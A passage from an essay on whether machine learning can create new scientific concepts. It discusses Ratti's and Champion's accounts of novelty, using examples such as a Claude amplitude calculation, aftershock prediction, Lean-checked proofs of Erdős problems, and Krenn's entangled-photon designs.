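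Claude needed $1,000 to $2,000 of computing and little guidance beyond instructions to keep going. The physicist Lance Dixon had techniques for validating the answer. Claude reportedly used known methods of calculation, so the surprise was how little money and human work the calculation took. A specialist who had thought nine loops were impractical would have to revise that opinion, but not their understanding of how to calculate an amplitude.

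### Can machine learning change the concepts?

None of these examples clearly introduces a new concept, and some philosophers doubt that machine learning can. Ratti (2020), in *What Kind of Novelties Can Machine Learning Possibly Generate?*, argues that in molecular biology, machine learning either recognises instances of existing knowledge or produces models that are novel "in a weak sense". Ratti distinguishes three levels of novelty. A result may add a model to an accepted family, require a change to that family, or change the concepts biologists use to describe their subject. He thinks machine learning achieves only the first in practice.

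His reasons concern how biologists use these systems. People label the training examples with existing concepts, or use existing concepts to interpret the groups a program finds. When a program gives an unexpected answer, they rely on accepted theory to decide whether to trust it, so an answer that contradicts the theory tends to look like a mistake.

Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, replies that starting from existing concepts need not prevent people from revising them. In one of Champion's examples, researchers trained a neural network to predict where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. The concept of an aftershock was old, but scientists poorly understood what determines where aftershocks occur. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.849, compared with 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then found three physical quantities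 that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Champion counts this as strong novelty because it showed where to look for a better theory, even before anyone had one.

Champion also counts a result as strongly novel if it makes people aware of a possibility they had never considered. This standard is easier to meet than Ratti's, and part of their disagreement is about the definition of strong novelty. Ratti could be right that machine learning has not changed biology's basic concepts even if Champion is right that it has changed the direction of research.

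Ratti limits his argument to biology, and one part of it doesn't apply to formal mathematics. A proof checker accepts a correct proof however implausible the result looks. Erdős expected the opposite answers to problems 1 and 74, but his opinion didn't affect whether Lean accepted Astra's proofs. A machine can therefore overturn a mathematical belief without anyone first finding the result plausible. People must still judge whether its proof also contains a useful new concept.

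In another of Champion's cases, people developed a new concept by studying a machine's result. Mario Krenn and colleagues used a search program to design experiments with entangled photons, whose properties are linked. The design could use only two crystals. The physicists thought each crystal could produce photon pairs entangled in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a design with ten. The design relied on a technique that physicists already used for other purposes, but the program couldn't explain why the design worked. Krenn's team investigated it, named the principle "entanglement by path identity" and applied it to other experiments. Bloom's restatement of Astra's proof in terms of lattices is a similar first step, but mathematicians don't yet know whether it helps with any other problem.
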